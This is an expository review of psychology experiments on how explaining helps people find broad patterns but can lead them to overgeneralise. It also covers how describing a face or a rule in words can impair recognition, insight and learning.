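Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, start from a philosophical theory that people explain something by showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone, and germs passing between people generally cause illness. According to the theory, an explanation is better when its pattern covers more cases. If people share this standard, trying to explain something should lead them to look for patterns, especially broad ones. Williams and Lombrozo call this the subsumptive constraints account because explaining constrains learners to subsume a case under a pattern, or treat it as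 an instance of that pattern.

Three experiments tested the account with drawings of eight alien robots, four labelled "glorp" and four labelled "drent". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an obvious guide but worked for only six of the eight. Foot shape was harder to spot but worked for all eight. Every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat feet, though no two robots had the same feet. In each experiment, some people explained why robots might belong to their type while others did something else. Afterwards, everyone had to say what distinguished the two types.

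| Experiment | What people did | Found the foot rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained each robot in writing | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| 1 | Described each robot in writing | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| 2 | Explained aloud two robots that broke the body rule | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| 2 | Explained aloud two robots that fitted the body rule | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| 2 | Thought aloud about two robots that broke the body rule | 8 of 60 (13%) |
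| 2 | Thought aloud about two robots that fitted the body rule | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| 3 | Explained all the robots in writing | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| 3 | Studied the robots in any way they liked | 8 of 60 (13%) |

The second experiment directly tests whether talking alone produces the benefit, since everyone in it talked for the same length of time. About three times as many people found the foot rule when explaining as when thinking aloud. Greater attention to the robots doesn't account for the effect either. In the first experiment, people who described the robots mentioned the feet more often than people who explained, but they named particular shapes, such as triangles, and rarely noticed what the shapes had in common.

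People could also have taken the request to explain as a hint that there was a rule to find. To guard against this, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in the second and third experiments that they would later have to classify robots. In the third, they also asked how likely it was that a single feature separated the types. The average answer was 38 percent among people who explained and 42 percent among those who didn't, so the request did not make people more confident that such a feature existed.

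Participants had no mental model of glorps before the experiment, so these results are hard to explain as the repair of an old one. But people can form a false belief within minutes. Of the 60 people who explained robots that broke the body rule, 10 still relied on body shape, compared with 19 of the 60 who explained robots that fitted it. This difference just missed statistical significance. Thinking aloud about the exceptions brought no such drop, although most people in that group remembered that there were exceptions. People who notice a problem with a belief may not give the belief up unless they also try to explain the problem.

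Most of the people who explained still didn't find the foot rule. Some of them may not have tried very hard. In the third experiment, 14 of the 29 people who said they had followed the request to explain found the rule, compared with 3 of the 31 who said they hadn't explained or weren't sure. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who found the rule may have been more willing to say they had explained.

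An older result fits the account less well. Gagné and Smith also told some people to look for a general principle behind the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but this had no effect on how they did on the six-disk test. If explaining works by making people search for patterns, telling them to search ought to help too. Perhaps people search better when they have to explain a particular move or robot than when they are only told to find a general principle.

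### What people already know

Many patterns can fit the same eight robots, and most of them are coincidences. A learner has to guess which will hold for new cases, and prior knowledge can help. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, therefore predicted that people would draw more on what they know when they explain.

In the first of four experiments, 407 students saw eight robots for two minutes. This time two patterns, one in the feet and one in the antennae, each covered all eight. One type had pointy feet and a shorter left antenna, and the other had flat feet and a shorter right antenna. Half the students saw the types labeled "glorp" and "drent", and the other half saw them labeled "outdoor" and "indoor". The meaningful labels gave students a reason to care about feet, since pointy feet might suit rough ground, but no obvious reason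 to care about antennae. Within each half, some students explained why the robots belonged to their types and others studied freely.

Students were most likely to notice the feet when they both explained and had the meaningful labels. The labels made no reliable difference to students who studied freely. When the labels were nonsense words, explaining made no reliable difference to how many students noticed the feet, and those who explained tended to find the antenna pattern instead. The evidence that explaining and labels worked together was only just statistically significant in this experiment, but the second experiment found this too. In the fourth experiment, the effect weakened when students believed their prior knowledge was irrelevant to which robots belonged to which type. This supports the idea that people use their prior knowledge to judge how far a pattern extends.

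In the first experiment, students who explained were much more likely than the others to find one pattern, but no more likely to find both. Among students who had found one of the patterns, those who explained were less likely to have found the other as well. They seem to have stopped looking once they had a pattern that accounted for all the robots. This suggests that explaining doesn't just make people work harder, because extra effort should have helped them find both patterns.

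### Three ways to explain a minus sign

The line Fax = −Fa cos 30° illustrates how the accounts differ. Students could explain it in three ways, depending on what they already believed and what they were looking at.

A student who fills a gap knows what a component is and why the cosine is there, but has no rule for the sign. She works one out and adds it to what she already knows, without giving up any of it. In Cascade's version, the rule applies only to the x-axis. Later, the solution gives the vertical component of the pull along the third string as Fcy = −Fc, and that minus sign would need a separate rule.

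Another student might believe that every force symbol stands for how hard something pulls. A strength can't be negative, so the minus sign looks to him like a misprint. To explain it, he has to give up this belief and accept that Fax also gives the direction of the string's pull. This changes how he reads the rest of the solution, including the earlier line Fax + Fbx = 0, where Fbx is the sideways part of the pull along the right-hand string. If both terms were strengths without direction, they could add up to zero only if neither string pulled sideways. Once he understands that they have directions, he can read the line as saying that the two sideways pulls cancel.

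A student who searches for a pattern compares the line with the lines around it. Two of the solution's five components have a minus sign, Fax, which points left, and Fcy, which points down. She might first guess that the left-hand string gets a minus sign, but that string's vertical component, Fay = Fa sin 30°, is positive. The rule "left and down are negative" fits all five components. She has learned a broader rule than Cascade's from the same page, but she may not know why it holds.

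The student who got stuck on this line eventually made a remark about it that would fit any of these three accounts. VanLehn and colleagues read it as gap filling, mainly because she had checked her earlier work and then searched for one small missing piece. A single remark can't rule out the other two accounts.

### Where the accounts disagree

More than one account may be true, even for the same student, and Williams and Lombrozo expect explaining to help in several ways. But the accounts make different predictions about when it will help.

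If explaining helps by filling gaps, it should help little when a text leaves nothing out. This fits the finding that prompts added nothing once a lesson had taught children what the equals sign means. It fits less well with the average benefit of 0.35 over control groups that received explanations, unless those explanations were incomplete or learners ignored them. Model repair predicts that explaining even a complete text will help learners whose beliefs contradict it. Pattern search predicts a benefit whenever the facts share a pattern that nobody has pointed out, as with the sheet that showed every robot with its correct label.

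The accounts also differ on who should benefit most. If explaining works by filling gaps, it should help learners who know enough to infer what is missing. If it works by repairing a mental model, it should help people with a definite but wrong idea more than people with no idea. If it works by prompting a search for patterns, it should help people whose knowledge points towards the right pattern, and it could distract others. Studies that measure only how much learners know at the start have had mixed results, perhaps because they don't separate missing knowledge from false beliefs.

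Only pattern search gives a clear reason to expect explaining to have a drawback even when it works. Someone looking for what the robots have in common has less reason to remember that one was blue and brown. In the first robot experiment, people who described the robots were later better at recognising the typical ones than people who explained them. The other two experiments in the 2010 paper found no such difference, so the drawback may be small or may depend on what people do instead of explaining.

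The accounts disagree most about irregular material. If explaining works by filling gaps, it can still produce errors, as it did in Cascade when there were no records to guide it, but better knowledge should prevent most of them. If people who explain are looking for broad patterns, even capable learners should go wrong when a rule has many exceptions or when there is no rule.

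## When does explaining lead people to a wrong conclusion?

Most experiments on self-explanation use material with a true rule to find, such as a law of physics or a rule that covers every robot. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments with patterns that sometimes had exceptions. They tested whether explaining would make people overgeneralise, which means applying a rule to its exceptions.

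### Vehicles for hot and cold places

In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up types, Dax and Kez. They saw a list of five features for each vehicle. One was a colour that no other vehicle had. Another suited either a cold climate, like heavy insulation, or a hot one, like being used on safaris. The other three (the transmission, the seat covers and the number of doors) were unrelated to the type. People had up to ten seconds to choose a type, then saw the right answer and studied the vehicle for another seven seconds. During that time, half of them explained aloud why the vehicle might be of that type, and the other half said whatever they were thinking. They repeated the ten vehicles until they sorted all of them correctly or had done 15 rounds.

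For some people the climate pattern was reliable, so every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the others it was misleading, because in each round the researchers swapped the climate features of a randomly chosen Dax and Kez. Here is how a round might have looked if they had swapped those of the red and maroon vehicles:

| Colour | Climate feature | Type you would guess from the climate | Correct type |
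|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Drives on glaciers | Dax | Dax |
| Silver | Made in Norway | Dax | Dax |
| Purple | Used in mountain climbing | Dax | Dax |
| Red | Lightly insulated | Kez | Dax |
| Yellow | Has treads | Dax | Dax |
| Cyan | Drives in jungles | Kez | Kez |
| Magenta | Made in Africa | Kez | Kez |
| Olive | Has wheels | Kez | Kez |
| Maroon | Heavily insulated | Dax | Kez |
| Lime | Used on safaris | Kez | Kez |

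Someone who sorts by climate gets eight of the ten vehicles right, and eight again in the next round. The errors are probably on different vehicles the second time, so remembering the earlier exceptions doesn't help. Someone who memorises that the red one is a Dax, the maroon one is a Kez and so on has ten separate facts to learn, but can then get all ten right in every round.

With the misleading pattern, 52 percent of the people who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. The explainers also took more rounds on average (d = 0.38). With the reliable pattern, the explainers learned slightly faster than the others (d = 0.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

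Requiring a perfect round is a strict standard, since a person who settles at eight out of ten fails just as a person who guesses does. The later tests reveal more about what people had learned. Williams and colleagues showed participants one feature at a time, such as "blue" or "heavily insulated", and asked which type of vehicle it belonged to. The explainers made fewer errors than the others on the climate features (d = 0.40) and more errors on the colours (d = 0.31). If explaining had only made people pay more attention, they should have done better on both. The explainers knew the colours less well even when the pattern was reliable, but in that case this didn't hurt their sorting, because the climate features were enough to classify every vehicle.

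In another test, the two kinds of knowledge gave conflicting answers. For example, a blue, lightly insulated vehicle was a Dax by its colour but a Kez by its climate. Explainers classified by climate more often than people who had thought aloud, whether or not the pattern had been reliable. They were also more likely to mention climate, and less likely to mention colour, when describing in their own words how the two types differed.

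Everyone talked while studying, so talking alone can't account for these differences. A computer error destroyed nearly all of the recordings, so it's unclear what the explainers said and whether those who kept appealing to the climate were the ones who got stuck.

### Who gives to charity?

As in the robot experiments, being asked to explain may have led participants to expect a pattern. In their second experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore told the control group that they would have to explain later, so that both groups would have the same expectation while studying.

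This time 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each individual had a photograph, a name, an age and a personality trait, along with a college subject and a home region that didn't help predict giving. Steven, for example, was 25 and friendly, and rarely gave. Giving followed one pattern in age and another in personality. In one version, young people and extraverts rarely gave, while older people and introverts often did. Other participants saw the reverse, to account for any existing beliefs about who is generous. When the patterns were misleading, each had two exceptions. Karen, for instance, was 26 but gave often. The exceptions stayed the same throughout, so people could have learned them along with the patterns.

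Participants went through the ten individuals five times, and the researchers counted errors, which avoids the problem of the all-or-nothing standard. Explaining made no reliable difference when the patterns held for all ten individuals. When the patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more errors than the control group (d = 0.54), especially on the exceptions. The gap was present by the second round and remained in the fifth, even though participants saw the right answer after every guess.

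The explainers did no better than the control group on the individuals who fitted both patterns. This is a little odd if they were relying on a pattern, because either one should have given them the right answers there. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who ran into an exception to the age pattern switched to the personality pattern, and back again, instead of giving up on patterns. That is plausible, but they had no direct evidence for it.

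The evidence is less clear on whether the harm wears off. *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (2011), an earlier study by the same three researchers, tested 188 people on similar materials, with a single personality pattern that was right for eight of the ten individuals. Explaining again increased errors when the pattern had exceptions, but the disadvantage shrank over four rounds. Perhaps people abandon a pattern more easily when it is the only one to try. In daily life people often get no correction, so a mistaken rule could last longer than it did in either experiment.

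People trusted a real pattern too far, although the word "illusory" in the title suggests that they saw a pattern that wasn't there. Williams and colleagues worry that something similar could happen outside the laboratory. Someone who tries to explain why her friend Anna often gives to charity, instead of just remembering that she does, may decide it's because Anna is a woman, or a student, and form a stereotype. The researchers also suggest that explaining chance events could strengthen superstitions and conspiracy theories, but neither of these studies asked people to explain purely random events, so this remains a guess.

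Overgeneralising is sometimes reasonable. When observations are noisy, some apparent exceptions are errors, and a learner who takes each one seriously may miss a real pattern. Most of the important patterns in school mathematics and science are reliable, so ignoring a few odd cases there may do less harm than missing the rule.

### What explainers overlook or forget

Other studies have found harms from explaining that fit the same account, though their results could be interpreted in other ways. Williams and colleagues report that Kuhn and Katz (2009) found that students who had explained causal claims were more likely to justify later claims by describing how the cause might work, and tended to ignore covariation evidence, which shows whether the supposed cause and effect occur together. A plausible mechanism can make a false claim seem well supported. For example, a student might defend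 the claim that a fertiliser helps plants grow by describing how roots absorb it, without checking whether the fertilised plants grew taller.

In the tax-law experiment, which Berthold and colleagues published in 2011, prompts about principles made learners worse at the procedures. Williams and colleagues think the prompts led learners to generalise about concepts because the prompts were about concepts. A simpler reading is that the prompted learners, who did fewer calculations, got too little practice. This kind of trade-off doesn't easily explain the vehicle results, because the prompt there asked about one particular vehicle and, if anything, should have drawn attention to what was special about it.

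Explaining a case can also leave people with a poorer memory of it. In *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, Needham and Begg (1991) gave students a story about someone who solves a puzzle, then a new puzzle that needed the same idea. In a classic pair of this kind, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, and the same idea works for destroying a tumour with weak rays from many directions. People often fail to see the connection unless someone points it out.

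Some students had to work out why the solution in the story was correct, and others had to memorise the story. The experimenter then explained the solution to everyone. In the first experiment, 60 students did this with five stories. Those who had tried to explain the solutions solved 90 percent of the new puzzles, compared with 69 percent for those who had memorised the stories, even though the explanations students wrote were nearly always wrong.

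The fifth experiment, with 142 students, tested memory as well. Each student worked with one story and one new puzzle:

| What students did with the story | Solved the new puzzle | Recalled the solution in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to explain the solution | 70% | 24% |
| Tried to memorise the story | 44% | 61% |

Of the 50 explainers who solved the new puzzle, 34 couldn't recall the solution they had heard in the story, although they had in effect used it. But the comparison group was deliberately memorising, so the table doesn't show that explaining damages memory. A group that only read the story might have recalled no more than the explainers did.

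Needham and Begg also found that a failed explanation helps only if a correct one follows it. When the experimenter reread the story instead of explaining the solution, the explainers solved 70 percent of the new puzzles and the memorisers 58 percent, a difference that was no longer reliable. The students' wrong explanations seem to have done little harm in this study, probably because they heard the right one within minutes.

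### Explaining a contradiction away

The people sorting vehicles had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its type, whether or not it fitted the pattern. In other experiments, people had to explain how an open contradiction could have come about. Suppose you learn that if a person does regular aerobic exercise, her heart gets stronger, and then that someone did so but her heart didn't. Taken literally, these two statements can't both be true. Kelly and Khemlani (2021), in *Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts*, use this example from earlier research and note that people often respond with something like "perhaps she has a health condition".

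In five studies, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012, *Hidden conflicts*) found that people were worse at detecting an inconsistency after they had explained it. People could detect comparable inconsistencies that they had not explained. The effect did not appear when people judged which of the events was more surprising, so thinking about the statements was not enough to cause it. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and another found the same effect when each person took part in every condition.

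The explanation seems to change how people read the general statement. After thinking of a health condition, they take "exercise strengthens the heart" to mean that it usually does, which makes the two statements compatible. It's debatable whether this is a mistake. People rarely mean such statements to hold without exception, and *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this line of research, acknowledges that reading them loosely is often practical. But an explanation can have this effect whether or not it is true. Suppose a manual states that a valve closes whenever the pressure is high, and the records show that it once stayed open at high pressure. An engineer who thinks of a faulty sensor as the explanation may stop noticing that the manual's claim is false as written, without having checked the sensor.

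People readily choose such explanations. In one of Kelly and Khemlani's experiments, participants read that a concert ran from 9pm to 11pm and that Ruthie attended it but arrived at 11:30pm. They could choose a denial (she did not attend), an explanation (the concert was delayed by two hours), or the answer that nothing followed. On inconsistent problems like this one, they chose the explanation 82 percent of the time and the denial 10 percent, though the problem mentioned no delay. The two options were not quite comparable, because the denial rejected Ruthie's attendance while the explanation changed the time of the concert. In a follow-up where both options concerned the time of the event, people still often preferred the explanation.

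Here, as in the results on vehicles, people who explained kept the general rule despite the evidence against it. With the vehicles, they gave too little weight to exceptions, whereas here explaining made people more willing to allow for them. People may be content with a rule that has exceptions as long as they can think of a cause for each one. A health condition can account for a heart that doesn't get stronger, but nothing obvious accounts for a heavily insulated vehicle of the hot-climate type.

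### When explaining changes people's minds

In *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, Brockbank and Walker (2022) conclude from earlier research that explaining makes learners less attentive to counterevidence in some settings, but helps them revise their beliefs when the counterevidence is strong enough. For the second point, they cite a 2016 study by Walker and colleagues and a 2017 study by Macris and Sobel.

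The share of exceptions can't fully explain what makes counterevidence strong enough. In the robot experiments, the body-shape rule failed for two robots in eight, and explaining helped people find a better rule. In the vehicle experiment, the climate rule failed for two vehicles in ten, which isn't much less, but explaining made people worse at the task. The more important difference is probably that the robots had another pattern, in their feet, that covered every case, while the vehicles had no such pattern and people could only memorise the ten colours.

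Kon and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, looked more closely at what people look for when they explain. They showed people eight imaginary creatures, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. Most of the fly-eaters lived on land and most of the crab-eaters in water, so habitat was an easy clue, but it failed for two of the eight. The direction of the snout was harder to notice but worked for all eight. For some participants, the two exceptions had nothing in common. For others, both were newborns, recognisable by their green colour, so these participants could predict every creature's food from its habitat if they remembered to reverse the rule for newborns.

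If explainers only wanted correct predictions, a rule and a list of exceptions should have satisfied them. In the first experiment, which analysed 319 people, those who explained found the snout rule more often than those who wrote down their thoughts, and there was no reliable sign that the newborns made a difference. But among people who saw the newborns, the benefit of explaining was too small to be statistically significant on its own. A second experiment, with feedback after each prediction, gave a similar result that was only just significant. The results give some support to the view that explainers keep looking for a single rule without exceptions even when they don't need one to predict correctly, but they don't settle it.

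That kind of persistence helps with snouts, and it would explain why people got stuck on the vehicles. Explainers may also judge broad rules too generously once they have thought of them. Brockbank and Walker tested these two possibilities separately. In their first experiment, 86 students saw which fishing lures caught fish and either explained or described each result. The lures that worked all had a pointed shape at the bottom. Across two experiments, the explainers were better at coming up with broad, abstract rules, but when everyone rated a list of possible rules, explaining didn't affect their ratings. If the same holds for misleading patterns, showing people the alternatives might protect them. But the lure rule had no exceptions, so the experiments don't show how explainers would rate a rule that was wrong a fifth of the time.

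These results best fit the view that explaining tends to help when the material contains a pattern that covers every case and that the learner has a fair chance of finding. Exceptions to a first guess can then push people towards the better rule. Explaining tends to do harm when the best available pattern has exceptions and the learner needs to get those cases right. None of these experiments varied both the number of exceptions and the availability of a better rule, so it's hard to say how much each matters. The distinction is also more useful to a teacher who already knows the material than to a student who doesn't. The people who kept looking for a rule about vehicles were doing the same thing as the people who found the one about snouts, and neither group could know while studying whether such a rule existed.

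## When does putting something into words make people worse at it?

When explaining misleads people, it is usually because they trust a pattern too far, but putting something into words can also make people worse at a task when they aren't looking for a pattern. People can hardly describe some of the things they know, such as what makes a friend's face look different from a stranger's, and trying to describe these things can make them harder to recognise. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and it is an exception to the finding that thinking aloud rarely changes how well people do a task. Researchers have also claimed that putting thoughts into words harms problem solving, learning and decision making, and some of these claims have held up much better than others.

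### Describing a bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, half of them wrote a description of the robber and the other half did some unrelated writing. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, or could say he wasn't there. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 (39 percent) chose correctly, compared with 28 (64 percent) of the 44 who hadn't.

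Psychology textbooks reported this gap of 25 percentage points, but most later studies found a smaller one. A 2001 meta-analysis estimated it at about 12 points. Even that may have been too high, because the published studies included more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that some studies that found no effect went unpublished. Schooler himself had remarked that the effect seemed to be shrinking.

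Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had 31 laboratories repeat the experiment, using the original video and photographs and a procedure that Schooler had helped to write. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber's face in as much detail as possible or listing countries and capitals, and 20 minutes on a crossword. One laboratory then noticed an error in the instructions. People were describing the robber straight after the video and then doing the crossword, whereas participants in the 1990 experiment had described him after the delay. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers arranged a second round with the original order, and 22 of the laboratories took part.

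Averaged across the laboratories, people's choices were roughly as follows:

| When people wrote | What they wrote | Chose the robber | Chose someone else | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the video, 20 minutes before the photographs | Description of the robber | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| Just after the video, 20 minutes before the photographs | Countries and capitals | 55% | 26% | 19% |
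| 20 minutes after the video, just before the photographs | Description of the robber | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the photographs | Countries and capitals | 54% | 25% | 21% |

When people described the robber immediately, the estimated deficit was 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory could distinguish it from zero, and Alogna and colleagues detected it only by combining the results of about 3,700 people. When people described him after 20 minutes, the deficit was 16 points (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction.

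Schooler wrote in a commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), that the results gave "unequivocal support" to verbal overshadowing. That is fair for the original order of tasks, where the effect is probably somewhat smaller than first estimated but still large. With the other order, the effect is small enough that most witnesses would make the same choice whether or not they had described the robber.

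### Why the timing matters

Swapping the two tasks changed two delays at once. People who did the crossword first described the robber's face 20 minutes after seeing it, so their memory of it may have faded and made their descriptions less accurate. They also went straight from describing the robber to looking at the photographs. Either change could explain the larger deficit, and the experiment can't separate them. The control groups did equally well with both orders, so the crossword's position seems to have mattered only for people who described the robber.

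Which delay is responsible matters in practice. Witnesses usually describe a criminal some time after the crime, so if the harm comes from describing a face after a delay, it could affect most cases. But witnesses seldom see a lineup immediately after giving a description, so if the harm comes from having only just described the face, it should rarely affect a real investigation.

Earlier experiments favour the more reassuring possibility. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reports that Finger and Pezdek found a weaker effect in 1999 when they left a substantial delay between the description and the test. In 2002, Finger got a similar result by having people listen to music or work on a maze in between. Police need descriptions to find a suspect, so on this evidence it would make more sense to leave a gap before the lineup than to stop asking for descriptions.

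### What happens to the memory?

Chin and Schooler compare three explanations of verbal overshadowing. The original explanation was that the description interferes with the memory. A witness who writes that the robber had a big nose may later look for a big nose, although the robber's was only slightly larger than average. Several findings support this. In a 2001 experiment by Meissner and colleagues, the harm was greatest when people had to fill 25 lines with description, even if that meant guessing. In Finger and Pezdek's study, people who gave more incorrect details did worse at recognising the face.

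This explanation also predicts that describing something harms people most when they perceive more than they can express. Melcher and Schooler tested this in 1996 by having people taste a wine, then either describe it or do something else, and then try to identify it among others. Describing the wine made only untrained wine drinkers worse at identifying it. Presumably, trained tasters had the vocabulary for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had noticed little that they couldn't put into words. Melcher and Schooler had not assigned people to these groups at random, so in 2004 they trained people to recognise mushrooms. Describing a mushroom made people worse at recognising it if their training had been visual, but tended to help those who had learned concepts for telling mushrooms apart.

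The description probably doesn't erase the visual memory, even if it interferes with it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) point to one of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to recognise the face reduced the harm. That result makes more sense if people consult the visual memory first and the verbal one afterwards than if the visual memory is gone.

But other results are hard to explain by what people wrote. In many studies, people who gave better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. Describing one face can also make people worse at recognising another that they saw but didn't describe. In a 1997 experiment by Westerman and Larsen, even describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, although a description of a car can't contain wrong details about the face.

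These findings led to a second explanation, that describing a face changes how people look at the photographs. People recognise a face mainly by how it looks as a whole, but they describe it feature by feature. If they are still thinking about separate features when they see the photographs, they may do worse with every face, including faces they never described. Macrae and Lewis tested this in 2001 with the same robbery video but no descriptions. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S made of little Js. Compared with a control group, people who named the large letters were later better at picking out the robber, and people who named the small letters were worse.

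This explanation also fits the findings on delay, since a way of looking could wear off in a few minutes. It does not easily explain the results of studies in which people name pictures as they first see them, because the words are then already part of how they take in the picture. Chin and Schooler also note that hardly anyone had measured the supposed change directly, for example by checking whether people who have just described a face pay more attention to the small letters.

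A third possibility is that describing a face makes people more cautious. The attempt may convince them that they don't remember the face well, so they decline to choose anyone. In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky found that people who had described the culprit did better than others when the culprit was missing from the lineup, as one would expect if they were choosing less often. Overshadowing disappeared when people had to choose somebody. But two other studies found it even then, so caution can't be the only cause.

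The 2014 replication provides another check. If describing the robber only made people more cautious, they should mostly give up their least certain choices, and the choices they still made should be at least as accurate as the control group's. But when people described him just before seeing the photographs, about 60 percent of those who chose someone were right, compared with 68 percent in the control group. They seem to have been worse at telling the faces apart, as well as less willing to choose. When people described him 20 minutes before the photographs, the figures were 69 and 68 percent, so caution alone could explain the small deficit in that condition. This check is rough because the robber was in every lineup. Lineups without him would show more clearly how much of the effect is caution.

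For faces, the best-supported explanation is a change in how people look at them, since it accounts for both the poorer recognition of faces that weren't described and the recovery over time. Caution probably contributes too. Chin and Schooler expect different causes to matter in different situations. That would fit the report in *When do words hurt?* that changing the final memory task can alter or even reverse the effect.

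### Does talking get in the way of insight?

Some puzzles seem to depend on a kind of thinking that people can't report. In one, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs. He divides it in half, ties the halves together and escapes. Most people picture him cutting the rope across the middle and get stuck. The answer, that he splits it lengthwise, tends to arrive suddenly. Psychologists call this an insight problem, and distinguish it from problems that people can work through in steps, such as using a list of clues to deduce who committed a crime.

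Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) suggested in *Thoughts Beyond Words* that people solve insight problems by searching memory outside awareness, and that talking keeps their attention on the ideas they can already state, which are usually the wrong ones. In their first two experiments, they interrupted students two minutes into each puzzle. Students who spent the break writing down how they had been trying to solve the puzzle went on to solve 36 and 37 percent of them, while those who did a crossword solved 46 and 48 percent. In the second experiment, students who had no break solved 51 percent, so the crossword hadn't improved performance by giving people a rest.

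Ericsson and Simon had predicted that ordinary thinking aloud would do no harm. In the next two experiments, it made students worse at insight problems but not at step-by-step ones. In the last experiment, the difference was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than 2 on the others. But when the researchers advised students to try a new approach if they got stuck, thinking aloud harmed both types about equally. Schooler and colleagues suggested that the advice led students to treat every problem as if it might need an insight.

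The experiments on thinking aloud used only three insight problems, which the researchers had picked because they showed the strongest effects in earlier experiments. This weakens the evidence that insight depends on thoughts people can't put into words. Fleck and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, gave three insight problems to 45 students who thought aloud and 22 who didn't. The two groups solved about equally many. The students who thought aloud were faster on one problem, about lilies that double in number every day until they cover a lake.

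Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, saw another weakness in the 1993 study. At least two of its three insight problems involved picturing an arrangement of objects, while the step-by-step problems were mostly verbal. Talking might have done harm because people had to translate pictures into words, whether or not the problem needed an insight. To separate the two possibilities, they gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each of four kinds. Half of the students thought aloud. These are the percentages they solved, leaving out a few problems that nearly everyone or nearly no one solved:

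| Kind of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, needing insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial, needing insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, step by step | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, step by step | 41% | 35% |

People who thought aloud did slightly worse on both kinds of spatial problem, and whether a problem needed insight made no reliable difference. The gap between spatial and verbal problems was modest and only just statistically significant. But two of the three problems on which talkers did significantly worse were verbal insight problems, including the one about lilies. The third was a set of Raven's matrices, the visual patterns on which talking had helped older adults in another study. With 32 comparisons, one or two of these differences could easily be due to chance.

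The idea that words interfere with insight still has some support. In *When distraction helps*, Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) had 96 people work on three spatial insight problems. Some had to repeat a series of numbers aloud or listen to one while they worked, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. They did better than people who worked silently or thought aloud. Those who thought aloud were behind those who worked silently until past the halfway point, but had solved about as many problems by the time limit of seven and a half minutes, so talking may delay insight without preventing it. Different time limits don't explain all the disagreement between studies, though, because Gilhooly and colleagues allowed only four minutes per problem and found no special effect on insight. Ball and colleagues also used only spatial problems, so their results can't show that talking slows insight in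 general.

### Tilting a glass

Another spatial task shows more clearly that people can know something they would get wrong in words. Two straight-sided glasses are the same height and hold water at the same level, but one is wider. In 1999, Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black found that people asked to reason about whether the water would reach both rims at the same angle of tilt usually got it wrong. But when people closed their eyes, held a glass and tilted it until they imagined the water reaching the rim, they correctly tilted the narrow one farther.

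The answer follows from the fact that the water's surface stays level. As the glass tilts, the water climbs one side, and the farther that side is from the centre, the higher it climbs. If enough water remains to cover the bottom, it reaches the rim when

tan(angle) = 2 × (distance from water to rim) / (width of glass)

If the water starts 3 centimetres below the rim, a glass 6 centimetres wide has to tilt 45 degrees for the water to reach the rim, while a glass 10 centimetres wide has to tilt only about 31 degrees.

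This shows that imagining the movement works better than reasoning in words for this question, and that people asked for an answer don't necessarily use the better method. Anyone who knows the formula can still get it right in words. The result doesn't show that reasoning in words spoils the ability to imagine the movement.

### Looking for rules in meaningless strings

The difficulty of describing what one knows also comes up with rules that people learn from examples. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber began giving people strings of letters that looked random but followed a hidden set of rules, known as an artificial grammar. The grammar in Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, works like a small board game. You begin at the start and write a letter each time you move:

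| Where you are | Moves you can make |
|---|---|
| Start | Write T and go to A, or write P and go to C |
| A | Write S and stay at A, or write X and go to B |
| B | Write S and finish, or write X and go to C |
| C | Write T and stay at C, or write V and go to D |
| D | Write V and finish, or write P and go to B |

A string is legal if some series of moves produces it. PTVPS is legal, because P leads to C, T stays there, V leads to D, P leads to B and S finishes. Here are some strings from the experiment:

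| Legal | Illegal | Why the second string is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| TXS | TPXS | After T you are at A, where you can't write P |
| PTVPS | PTVSS | After PTV you are at D, where you can't write S |
| PTTVV | PTXVV | After PT you are at C, where you can't write X |

People who only memorise legal strings can later judge new ones better than chance, but they can't explain the rules well enough to account for their accuracy. In 1976, Reber found that people told to look for rules took longer to learn the strings and were worse at judging new ones than people who only memorised. Looking for rules may have used up attention they needed for memorising.

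Fallshore and Schooler avoided that problem by asking people to put the rules into words only after they had finished learning. Students memorised 15 strings without knowing that the strings followed rules. Ten then spent four minutes describing those rules, while eleven described the rules of a sport. Everyone then sorted 88 cards into legal and illegal strings. Students who had described the strings' rules got 47.7 right on average, and those who had described a sport got 56.1. Someone guessing would get about 44 right, so the first group had lost most of the benefit of its learning.

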